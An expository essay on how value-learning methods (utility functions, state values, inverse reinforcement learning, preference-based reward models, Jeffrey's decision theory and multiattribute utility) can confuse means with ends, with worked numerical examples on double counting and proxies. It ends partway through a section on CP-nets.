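# How value-learning systems represent means and ends among human values

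## Means, ends and the numbers that stand for them

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems that work out what people care about from what they do, choose or say, and then act on it. Most methods give each state of affairs a numerical score, with higher scores for what the person wants more. But people want many things only for what they bring about, such as a key to open a door or a vaccination to protect their health. A score alone does not distinguish a key someone wants for opening a door from one they want for a key collection.

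*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her likes and dislikes by watching what she picks. She picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables and have no taste for sweet food, or she may dislike vegetables but eat them because she wants to stay healthy and believes they help. The choice looks the same either way, but she would want different help. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them for her health. An assistant that had stored only "vegetables high, ice cream low" would keep serving vegetables in both cases. In the second case, it would be feeding her something she dislikes for a benefit she could have got more pleasantly.

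### Terminal and instrumental values

A terminal value, or end, is something a person values for itself. An instrumental value, or means, is something a person values because they expect it to bring about something else they value. The relation between the two is called a means-ends link. Philosophers often use "intrinsic" instead of "terminal", and Marklund and colleagues write about goals rather than values, but the distinction is the same.

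Links between means and ends form chains. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a person who wants chocolate from the supermarket. The person has to drive there and needs keys to open the car door, so the keys go into the pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, and the person takes the keys out again. The keys, the door, the car and the drive were only means to that chocolate, so they all lose their purpose at once. The person then has a chocolate pizza delivered. As with Alice's healthier ice cream, someone who knows the end can serve it by a means that nobody has yet tried.

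A chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give, so on Hume's account avoiding pain is an end in itself.

One thing can be both a means and an end. *Intrinsic values*, a teaching page from the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of owning a dog for companionship. The page counts anything a person wants as an end, so the dog qualifies automatically. On the stricter definition above, the dog is an end only if its owner would want one even without the companionship. A larger loss can also outweigh something valued for itself. Yudkowsky imagines that curing his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would then withhold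 the cure, but it would be odd to conclude that he had only ever valued her life as a means.

### Utility and belief

Decision theory keeps means and ends apart by giving them different places in the calculation. An outcome is a way things can turn out. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that higher numbers go to preferred outcomes. A world model is the agent's set of beliefs about what leads to what, with probabilities. The expected utility of an action is then the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes:

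EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

In Yudkowsky's worked example, the sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. Her brother believes that she will survive with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not. These are also the expected utilities of his two choices, so he gives it to her. If he came to believe the reverse, that penicillin made survival less likely, the expected utilities would swap and he would withhold the drug, even though his utility function had not changed. The value of penicillin comes from his world model and the utility of her survival, and is not itself part of the utility function.

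The same calculation works for the Alice who eats for her health, here with invented numbers. Suppose good health has a utility of 10, a pleasant taste has a utility of 2, and the two add. Suppose also that she puts her chance of staying healthy at 0.8 with vegetables and 0.5 with ice cream. Vegetables come to 8 and ice cream comes to 7 (5 for health plus 2 for taste), so she eats the vegetables. The assistant then finds an ice cream that leaves her chance of staying healthy at 0.75. It comes to 9.5 (7.5 plus 2), more than either of the others. An assistant that had stored only the totals, 8 and 7, could not have worked this out, because the new total depends on the two utilities and the probability, none of which can be recovered from the stored totals.

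### Rewards, and the value of a state

Most value-learning methods take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number called reward. A state is the situation at a given step, an action is something the program can do in that state, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as its simplest case. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat might learn a policy of switching the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

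The reward function sets how much reward each state or step brings, and designers mean it to express only ends. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Taking the opponent's queen earns no reward. Any sensible player still wants the queen, and reinforcement learning captures this with a second quantity, the state value. This is the total future reward expected from a state on, including any reward in the state itself. It depends on the policy the agent will follow afterwards. Unless a text says otherwise, that policy is the best one available.

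A three-step path shows the difference. Someone picks up a key, goes to a door, unlocks it and ends up in a room. Only the room brings a reward, which is 10. The last column of the table uses a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of what it would count now. Many reinforcement learning systems discount this way.

| Step | Reward | State value | State value with discounting |
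|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the key | 0 | 10 | 8.1 |
| At the door | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| In the room | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first two states have no reward but a high state value. Holding a wrong key, with no other key available, would also have a reward of 0, but its state value would be 0 too. If the person thought the right key had only a 50% chance of working, the undiscounted state value of holding it would fall from 10 to 5, and its reward would still be 0.

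The arithmetic behind the table is a simple form of what mathematicians call the Bellman equation. With reward attached to states, it reads:

V(s) = r(s) + β × (expected V of the next state, under the best action)

Here V is the state value, r the reward and β the discount factor. At the door, V is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9; one step earlier it is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The reward r represents the ends. The word "expected" stands for the world model's probabilities, which represent beliefs about what leads to what. V combines the two, so one cannot tell from V alone how much of it came from each.

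The word "value" also becomes ambiguous here. In ordinary speech and in philosophy, a person's values are the things they care about, means and ends alike. In reinforcement learning, a value is a technical quantity, V. The philosopher De Font-Reaulx writes a human value as an outcome paired with a number, and points out that people act on the total number, which is what an outcome is worth to them once they have counted its likely effects. This total corresponds to V, while what the person finds good in itself corresponds to reward. So "the system learned her values" could mean that it learned r or that it learned V, and for the Alice who dislikes vegetables these are very different. From here on, "value" by itself means something a person cares about, "terminal" means they care about it as an end, "instrumental" means they care about it as a means, and the technical quantity is always called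 "state value".

### Two ways of learning a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The program guesses a reward function, computes how someone who wanted that reward would act, compares this with what the person did, adjusts the guess and tries again. One widely used version assumes that people take better actions more often but don't always take the best one. It stops adjusting when the predicted and observed behaviour have the same features on average, such as the miles of hilly road per trip. This version also needs a world model to predict behaviour, and researchers commonly supply the true one, on the assumption that people's beliefs are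 correct. The output is a reward function, which gives a number for each state or for each action in each state. It is seldom the only one that would fit, since different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips. Barnes and colleagues estimated from these trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the routes their system recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better on their measure of quality.

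Preference-based reward learning asks people to compare instead of watching them act, which helps where nobody can demonstrate the task. The modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and marked which clip they preferred, or that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. A neural network gave every step in a clip a predicted reward. The sum of those rewards over the clip is its partial return, R, and the formula that ties returns to choices is:

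P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The network is trained until its predictions fit the choices people made, while a policy learns to maximize the predicted reward. About an hour of human comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement whose reward function is hard to write by hand.

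Language models are trained in much the same way, with answers in place of clips. As Lambert describes it, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each whole answer one number, which then guides the language model's training. He distinguishes the reward model, which rates the whole answer, from a value function, the network that estimates state value, which predicts how much reward remains from a given point. In the standard version, the next prompt is a fresh one from the dataset, so no later state follows from the answer. If a rater prefers an answer because of what its advice would lead to, the single number has to reflect that preference.

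The clips raise a similar difficulty. The formula counts only the reward inside the clip, but a person may well judge a clip by the situation at its end. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who compares stretches of a chess game and cares only about winning. That person may often choose the stretch in which the opponent loses the queen. Their choice reflects the state value, but the method records it as reward.

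Several kinds of evidence can help answer how much harm this does and what could replace a single score. Conceptual argument can establish what a score leaves out, whatever method produced it. Measurement theory gives the conditions under which adding separate scores is legitimate, and proofs settle when an observer can recover ends from choices at all. Experiments can test what an agent does once its reward function includes a means by mistake. Formal models can show that a system could store the links, but only studies of people can establish whether their values are actually connected that way. Tests on language models bear on how well current systems tell means from ends.

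## Conceptual arguments about what a utility function leaves out

Yudkowsky's penicillin example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* comes from a decision system with four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that maps each outcome to a utility, and a conditional probability function that maps each action to a probability for each outcome. He gives each part a type, meaning a kind of data. A strict programming language does not convert one type into another unless told to, and a program that mixes them up stops with an error.

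Utility and expected utility are both numbers, but they are different types in this system. The sister's survival is an outcome with a utility of 1, while giving her penicillin is an action with an expected utility of 0.9. The 0.9 can't be used in the utility function as if penicillin were good in itself. Yudkowsky compares the two quantities to wind speed and temperature, which are also numbers but not interchangeable.

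He uses the distinction against an imaginary philosopher who thinks everyone is selfish. The philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants the pleasant belief that he is doing well. But a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which would not make her happy. The philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others. This changes the subject from the outcomes she finds good to the action with the highest expected utility, and anyone who maximizes expected utility picks that action, selfish or not. A value-learning system makes the same mistake if it concludes that people find a thing good in itself because they chose it.

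### How means disappear and come back

The four-part system does not represent anything between an action and an outcome. If someone throws a rock and knocks an apple off a branch, the throw is the action, the apple on the ground is the outcome, and the flight of the rock does not appear. Because the system omits intermediate events, it also omits instrumental values. It does not separately represent the black hole that follows the sister's recovery in the earlier example either, because "she recovers and the Earth is swallowed" is one outcome with one utility.

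Means return once the system represents how events cause other events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that penicillin works by clearing the infection. The sister is certain to survive if the infection clears and has a 0.2 chance if it does not. Penicillin clears it with probability 0.875, and her body clears it unaided with probability 0.125. Her chances of survival are the same as before, 0.9 with the drug (0.875 + 0.125 × 0.2) and 0.3 without it. But the system now represents an intermediate event worth aiming for, since clearing the infection raises the expected utility from 0.2 to 1. The utility function is unchanged and still covers only her life and death.

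The middle event saves the brother work. If he hears of another antibiotic that clears the infection with probability 0.95, he can calculate its expected utility as 0.96 without new figures on survival. Yudkowsky argues that instrumental value is only this shortcut, and that a planner should drop it wherever it stops working. A drug that cleared the infection but destroyed her liver would get a high expected utility under the shortcut, even though it would kill her. His own example is a driver who needs to get into the car but would not rip the door off with a steam shovel. He calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that works until one of the details it hides starts to matter.

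### The objection that a ranking contains no reasons

In economics, a utility function is a set of numbers that represents a preference ranking. The simplest kind shows only the order of the options. A richer kind also shows the distances between them, which one can measure with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best for a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Neither kind of function shows why the person prefers Cardiff, which could be for the sea air or because a sister lives there.

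De Font-Reaulx turns this into an objection to how value learning represents people. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want the flu. A utility function can assign high numbers to both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but it cannot record that she wants the first because of the second. An inverse reinforcement learning program that observed her getting the shot might wrongly conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and it would then be unable to infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

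The missing inference matters because people care about far more things than their behaviour ever shows. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin or seen how the cousin behaves around scorpions, but he is confident that the cousin would not want one in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from things almost everyone values, such as health, and from what scorpions do.

Others have made the same complaint about decision theory in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that expected utility theory lacks the concepts to describe a person's reasons for their preferences. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) proposes adding them. In this theory, a person's motivating reasons and a rule for weighing combinations of reasons determine their preferences, so the preferences can change when the motivating reasons do.

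The strongest reply is that the reasons belong outside the utility function. Yudkowsky places instrumental values in the conditional probabilities, or more exactly in the causal network behind them. Miriam's utility function then needs an entry for flu but none for vaccination. Her wish for the vaccine, and its strength, follow from that entry and her belief that vaccination makes flu less likely, just as the brother's wish to give penicillin followed from his utilities and beliefs.

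I think most of this disagreement comes from the two senses of "utility function".

 

Yudkowsky's utility function expresses ends, because it covers only final outcomes. De Font-Reaulx means a function that covers everything a person wants, including means such as vaccinations, and he equates it with what reinforcement learning calls state value. His objection holds for that function, while the reply holds for a system that keeps utilities for ends alongside a world model. De Font-Reaulx's own remedy, a network of the person's beliefs about causes, is also a world model. The practical question is whether a learning system stores both the utilities and the world model, or only the values computed from them.

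A system that stores both a utility function and a world model can still lack some of the reasons behind a person's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it ranks two options without giving any information about why one is better. The paper grants that expected utility theory can derive preferences for means from preferences for ends, and its objection concerns the ends. For example, someone may want to be helpful. Judging whether an action was helpful requires estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. A high utility for "helpful" contains none of the information needed for that judgment. A world model can explain which actions bring about which outcomes, but not what counts as help.

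### Two people with the same ranking

The philosopher Schwarz points out that a preference for coffee over peppermint tea may come from liking the taste or from craving the caffeine. An example with invented numbers can test the objection and the reply. Dana cares only about taste, and assigns coffee a utility of 9, black tea 5 and water 1. Omar cares only about staying alert through the afternoon, which has a utility of 10 for him. He puts his chance of staying alert at 0.9 with coffee, 0.5 with black tea and 0.1 with water, so his expected utilities are also 9, 5 and 1. Dana and Omar therefore rank the drinks in the same order, with the same differences in utility between them. Their café then switches to a decaffeinated coffee that tastes exactly the same, and tells them both.

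| Drink | Dana before | Omar before | Dana after | Omar after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Black tea | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An assistant that stored only the totals would keep bringing Omar coffee, but one that stored his end and his beliefs would change a single probability and bring him tea. The second assistant could also suggest a caffeine tablet, which wasn't one of the original options and would be useless to Dana.

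A defender of rankings can correctly answer that Dana and Omar never ranked everything alike, because they would have put decaffeinated coffee in different places if it had been on the menu from the start. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's ranking of every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world satisfies certain axioms, it fixes one set of probabilities, and it fixes the utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit. Two people who shared such a ranking would therefore share their beliefs and ends. But the ranking has to include options that nobody could choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The rankings that a system can learn from behaviour are much smaller, and they do not determine people's reasons for their choices.

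People's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their ends. De Font-Reaulx describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. Telling him what is in the can would change his choice only if he wanted tuna. People with the same end can also rank options in opposite ways because their beliefs differ. In Yudkowsky's example, one person supports a gun ban because they expect it to reduce crime, and another opposes it because they expect it to increase crime. A system that had learned only their rankings would record this factual disagreement as a conflict of values.

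A ranking is enough while the options and the facts stay the same. Without the reasons behind the ranking, a system cannot tell how it should change after news, what an unfamiliar option is worth, or whether a choice rests on a mistake. Mistaken choices also raise a question that more information would not settle. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who smokes only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health, and asks whether an AI system should help them smoke. A system with only the ranking could not detect the false belief, so it would not consider the question.

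### Jeffrey's single scale

Savage kept the things people choose, the things they ultimately want and the things they are uncertain about in three separate categories. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey put them all in one. In his theory, which he set out in *The Logic of Decision*, people have beliefs and desires about propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. "It rains on Saturday" is a proposition, and so is "Miriam gets vaccinated". An act is just a proposition that the person has the power to make true. The desirability of a proposition p is

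Des(p) = sum over i of Des(p_i) × P(p_i | p)

Here the p_i are different ways p could be true, exactly one of which holds if p does. The desirability of p is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by the probability of each given p.

Suppose that for Miriam, a winter without flu has a desirability of 10 and a winter with flu has 0, whether or not she is vaccinated. She puts her chance of avoiding flu at 0.95 with the vaccine and 0.8 without it, so "vaccinated" has a desirability of 9.5 and "unvaccinated" has 8. Jeffrey's theory ranks all four propositions on one scale, so vaccination, which is a means, is measured in the same units as avoiding flu, which is an end. Because the theory has no separate quantity for expected desirability, the type error that Yudkowsky warned about cannot occur.

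The drawback is that nothing on the list marks an end. "No flu" is itself an average over the ways it could come true, such as a winter with a skiing holiday or a winter with a broken leg, and these can be divided further. The formula works the same way at every level and never needs a stopping point. One can still find Miriam's reason by looking at finer propositions. Without flu, the desirability is 10 whether or not she is vaccinated, and with flu it is 0 either way. Being vaccinated therefore adds nothing apart from its connection with flu. If she hated needles, "vaccinated and no flu" might have a desirability of 9.7 instead, and the 0.3 difference would come from her dislike of needles. De Font-Reaulx notes that Jeffrey's theory can represent structure in Miriam's values that ordinary utility functions cannot. It can do so because it includes probabilities as well as desirabilities.

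Those probabilities are hard to get from preferences alone. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved which preference rankings fit Jeffrey's formula, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same ranking can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. The philosopher James Joyce thinks this is the right result, because reasonable conditions on someone's preferences should not be enough to settle what they believe. A value-learning system may therefore need separate evidence about beliefs, which it could get, for instance, by asking Miriam which of two things she considers more likely.

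*Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* reports the further criticism that Jeffrey's conditional probabilities do not separate what an act causes from what it is merely evidence of. Suppose the vaccine does nothing, but the people who get it also tend to wash their hands. The chance of avoiding flu could still be 0.95 among the vaccinated and 0.8 among the rest, and the desirabilities would still be 9.5 and 8. News that Miriam had been vaccinated would be good news, but the vaccine would not be a means to avoiding flu. A means must be expected to contribute to its end, so the world model has to represent causes as well as correlations. De Font-Reaulx builds this requirement into his own formula.

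### Means that turn into ends

The agents described so far recalculate, but people often keep a value and forget where it came from. Yudkowsky points out that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief, although the first is about a means. He doubts that people store the full history of their values. They can reconstruct some of it by asking whether they would still want one thing if another were different, but he calls this error-prone "cognitive archaeology".

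In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued against psychologists who traced every adult motive back to a few instincts. He held that a motive can begin as a means and persist after its original purpose has gone, so that the connection between the two is only historical. His examples include a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea after becoming a wealthy banker, and a workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job even when careful work costs him money. Similarly, a student may choose a subject because the class is at a convenient hour and end up absorbed in it for life.

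Allport also cited experiments with animals. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it after they had eaten their fill. Rats trained on a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. In a study by Olson, a sticky liquid on rats' ears made them clean their ears. A month after the experiment began, they still did so unusually often, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation. These results show that behaviour can outlast its purpose, but not that the rats had come to value the behaviour, since a habit can persist without any desire for it. Allport's human examples are more convincing evidence of desire, but he offers them as illustrations and assumes the original motives, so they make it plausible that means turn into ends without showing how often this happens.

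This limits the reply that the links are in the world model. An ideal agent's instrumental values change as soon as its beliefs do, but the banker knows he no longer needs a sailor's wages and still wants to go to sea. By the definition used here, going to sea is now one of his ends, and it belongs in his utility function however it got there. A system that reasoned from his history would wrongly offer him money instead. Treating every leftover value as a new end would be just as wrong. Someone who still carries the key to a demolished house may only need reminding that the house is gone. If they then throw the key away, keeping it was a means they had forgotten to reconsider.

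### Ends that depend on conditions

Changing a fact and watching the response is a good way to find means, but it can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reports that philosophers traditionally describe intrinsic value as the value something has "in itself" or "for its own sake". In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argues that these phrases express different ideas. She separates the distinction between ends and means from the distinction between things that are good unconditionally and things that are good only under certain conditions. If she is right, something can be an end and still be good only conditionally.

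Korsgaard argues that confusing conditional goodness with instrumental goodness leads to the mistaken view that anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. A pianist might give up playing if she stopped enjoying it, but it does not follow that she plays in order to get enjoyment and would happily swap the piano for a pill that produced the same amount. Korsgaard defends Kant's view that rational choice can make a thing good against G. E. Moore's view that whether something is good as an end does not depend on anyone's interest in it.

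*A Distinction in Value* (1999) describes the traditional view that to value something for its own sake is to value it for its internal properties, so a perfect copy should be worth as much as the original. Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and John O'Neill all hold that some things are valuable as ends, but not because of their internal properties. Kagan's example is a pen that belonged to Abraham Lincoln. A collector may want the pen for its own sake, because of its history, and have no further use for it.

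A collector who wants a pen because it was Lincoln's will stop wanting it on learning that it is a replica, much as someone who wants a key will stop wanting it on learning that there is no door to open. Learning a new fact can therefore end either wish, although only the key is wanted as a means. Offering a substitute distinguishes the two wishes better, because any other key that opens the door will do, but another pen of the same make will not. A utility function over complete outcomes can represent the collector's end by assigning a high number to owning Lincoln's pen and a low one to owning a replica. Adding separate scores for "owning this pen" and "this pen was Lincoln's" cannot represent it, because the collector values the pen's history only if the collector owns the pen.

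## Measurement theory on scoring linked values separately

Adding separate scores is the standard way to weigh several values against each other, although it fails for Lincoln's pen. Decision analysts list the attributes that matter in a choice, score each option on every attribute, and add up the weighted scores. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) mentions a study for the US Air Force that compared 43 proposed systems in this way on 134 attributes. Measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent comparisons, gives exact conditions under which such a sum ranks the options as the person choosing would.

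### The conditions for adding

An additive utility function has the form

U(x1, ..., xn) = w1 × u1(x1) + ... + wn × un(xn)

Here x1 is the option's level on the first attribute, and u1 converts that level to a score from 0 (the worst level under consideration) to 1 (the best). The weights w1 to wn sum to 1. For someone choosing a flat, the attributes might be rent, commute and daylight.

When outcomes are certain and there are at least three attributes, a person's ranking fits such a function if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Smith and Dyer take this result from earlier work, including Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Mutual preferential independence means that the person's preferences over any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. Someone who would pay £100 more a month to cut 20 minutes from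 the journey must be willing to do so whether the flat is light or dark. The condition fails if they would work from home in a light flat and so stop caring about the journey.

Smith and Dyer wrote their paper after disagreeing about whether this condition was enough. Smith thought it was, but Dyer replied that it guarantees only that an additive function exists, and that analysts who find each attribute's score separately are assuming something more. In their example, a person judges a life by its quality q, from 0.2 to 1, its length l, up to 50 years, and a level of consumption that can be held fixed here. The person's true utility is q × √l. Preferential independence holds, and adding the logarithms of q and √l would rank every life correctly.

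An analyst who asks for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1 will probably hear 0.6. The additive function instead needs the quality at which the person would give up as many years to get there from 0.2 as to go from there to 1. That quality is about 0.45, because the person would give up 40 of 50 years for either step. Using answers like 0.6 can reverse a ranking. With equal weights, for instance, two years at quality 1 score 0.6 and eighteen years at quality 0.5 score 0.49, although the person's true utilities are 1.41 and 2.12. Asking about each attribute separately is safe only if the size of an improvement in one doesn't depend on the others. That condition fails here because better health is a bigger improvement for someone with longer to live.

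Scoring values separately requires a stronger condition, additive independence, when the choice is between gambles. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) defines it as the condition that two gambles are equally good whenever they give each attribute, considered separately, the same probabilities. Bacchus and Grove (1995) show how this can fail in *Graphical models for preference and utility*. Their agent assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. One gamble gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, and another gives a 1/2 chance of both health and wealth and a 1/2 chance of neither. Health and wealth each have a probability of 1/2 in both gambles, but the expected utilities are 2 and 2.5.

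Giving health 2 points and wealth 1 ranks this agent's four outcomes correctly when they are certain. But no pair of separate scores can represent its preferences over gambles, because health adds 4 to the agent's utility if the agent is wealthy and only 2 otherwise.

### Two meanings of "independent"

These conditions concern whether the worth of one thing depends on the level of another, not whether one causes the other. When people call two values independent, they may instead mean that neither is a means to the other. Two values can be independent in one sense but not the other.

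Bacchus and Grove's agent would assign the same utilities to the four combinations of health and wealth whether or not money buys health. Even if money didn't buy health and health didn't affect income, so that neither was a means to the other, their values would still not be additive.

The opposite case is a runner who enjoys running and also wants to be healthy. Each hour of running is equally enjoyable whatever the runner's health, and each improvement in health is worth the same however much they run. An additive utility function represents this person's values correctly, even though running is both an end and a means to health. The effect of running on health belongs in the world model, like the effect of penicillin on the sister's survival.

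A pure means also fits the formula, with a weight of zero. Once an outcome specifies that the door is open and the person is in the room, the key adds no value. Getting people to report that zero is difficult. Someone who exercises only for their health, when asked how important exercise is to them, will probably say it is very important because they are thinking of their health.

### Double counting

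Suppose this person has to choose between two programmes. Option A is built around exercise, while option B relies mainly on medical treatment and better sleep. An analyst who takes the stated importance of exercise at face value might give it a weight of 0.5 for every 1 on health. (The weights are not scaled to add up to 1 here, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

| Option | Health | Exercise | Score on health alone | Health + 0.5 × exercise |
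|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 6 | 10.5 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 7 | 8.5 |

B is better for health, the only thing this person ultimately wants, but A scores higher once exercise is added. A's health score of 6 already includes all the good its exercise does, so the extra 4.5 points for exercise count that good a second time. Even a small weight can cause this error, since any weight on exercise above 1/6 puts A ahead.

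In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a magazine column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which are the ends in a decision, from means objectives, which are ways of achieving those ends. He says that only fundamental objectives should be used to evaluate the options, since including the means as well "would constitute double counting".

His example is an oil pipeline. Following authorised safety procedures is a means to good construction, which is a means to fewer accidents during operation. Having fewer accidents saves lives, protects the environment and keeps the pipeline running, which reduces repair costs and raises revenue. A score sheet with separate entries for procedures, construction, accidents and deaths could count the same saved life four times. If a different route saved as many lives by avoiding towns, those lives would be counted only once or twice.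 The way of saving lives with the most steps listed would therefore score highest.

Keeney still suggests using means objectives to find new options, by asking what could improve each one. They also help analysts predict how well an option will do on the fundamental objectives. Analysts find the links between objectives by asking people why each one matters to them.

If the person in the table also enjoyed exercise, it should get its own weight, equal to what exercise would still be worth to them if their health came out the same either way. At 0.1 per point, B would stay ahead, 7.3 to 6.9. At 0.2, A would win, 7.8 to 7.6, and nothing would be counted twice. A rule that gave zero weight to everything that serves as a means would misrepresent the values of someone who also enjoys exercise.

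Double counting can also go unnoticed. If exercise and health rise and fall together across all the options, scoring exercise as well as health doesn't change how the options rank on health. But it still gives health too much weight relative to other values, such as cost, and it changes the health ranking once someone proposes a way to get healthy without exercise.

According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, independence conditions usually fail because the analyst has overlooked a fundamental objective or used a means as one, so checking the conditions can help detect the mistake. Two alarm clocks show why means tend to break the conditions. Suppose each clock wakes its owner with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and waking on time has a utility of 1. The first clock is worth 0.9, but the second adds only 0.09 because it matters only when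 the first fails. Scoring them separately would give the pair 1.8, which is more than the utility of certainly waking on time. The test doesn't prove whether a list contains a means, since Bacchus and Grove's agent fails it with two ends and the runner passes it with a means on the list.

### Proxies for ends that are hard to measure

Sometimes an end can't be scored directly. According to the summary of Keeney's book, an objective may have a natural measure, such as profit in dollars. If it has none, the analyst can construct one or use a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for the objective. A proxy is often a means. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, could judge its work on carbon monoxide by the amount emitted, the concentration in the air, the number of people exposed or the harm to their health. Each leads to the next, and emissions are much easier to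 measure than illness.

This exception is compatible with the rule against double counting because the proxy replaces the end in the sum. The agency should score either emissions or health effects, not both.

However, a proxy leaves out any other way of reaching the end. The agency can reduce the harm from carbon monoxide in ways other than reducing emissions, and a score based on emissions misses them. In the table above, an analyst who couldn't measure health and used exercise as the proxy would choose A by 9 to 3, although B is better for health. A proxy works well only when the options differ mainly in how much of the means they provide.

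Even a natural measure involves a choice about ends. Keeney's example is minimising loss of life. Counting deaths gives equal weight to the deaths of a ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old, but counting the expected years lost, 66 for the child and 6 for the older person, makes preventing the child's death eleven times as important.

Where the chain of means should stop also depends on the decision, because one decision's end can be another's means. According to the summary, quality of life is too broad an objective for choosing dinner, since most of what affects it has nothing to do with dinner. Keeney's fundamental objectives are therefore not always terminal values in the strict sense. An evaluation of a health programme, for example, may sensibly stop at health without asking what health is for. Adding the scores requires only that the same benefit isn't counted at two points along one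 chain.

### Models with links between attributes

Researchers have built models for people whose values don't add. Bacchus and Grove define generalized additive independence, which allows the attributes to be scored in overlapping groups. A dinner might have the utility

U(soup, wine, dessert) = f(soup, wine) + g(wine, dessert)

The function f is a table with a number for every combination of soup and wine, and g is a similar table for wine and dessert. This form is correct exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to the combinations within each group. It can represent the collector from the previous section with a table that covers owning the pen and the pen having been Lincoln's, and has a high number only where both are true. It also requires fewer numbers than scoring every combination. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations,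 but if each attribute interacts only with its neighbours in a row, nine tables of four numbers are enough.

Bacchus and Grove also draw a graph in which a line joins two attributes if the person cares how they are correlated, even when everything else is fixed. The lines have no direction and represent only how the person values the attributes. The graph would join health and wealth for the agent with utilities of 5, 2, 1 and 0, even if neither affected the other, but it would not join running and health for the runner, although one is a means to the other. A separate network of probabilities would represent what leads to what, and Bacchus and Grove expect the greatest reduction in computation when the two networks have similar shapes.

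In a CP-net, short for "conditional preference network", an arrow runs from one attribute to another if the first affects which level of the second the person prefers. Each preference holds with the remaining attributes fixed. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues designed the network in *CP-nets* (2004) for people who can rank options but can't put numbers on them.

Their smallest example has two boxes, "soup" and "wine", with an arrow from soup to wine. The soup box has a note that fish soup is better than vegetable soup. The wine box has two notes: white is better than red if the soup is fish, and red is better than white if it is vegetable. Together, the notes rank the four possible dinners from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish with red, vegetable with red, and vegetable with white.

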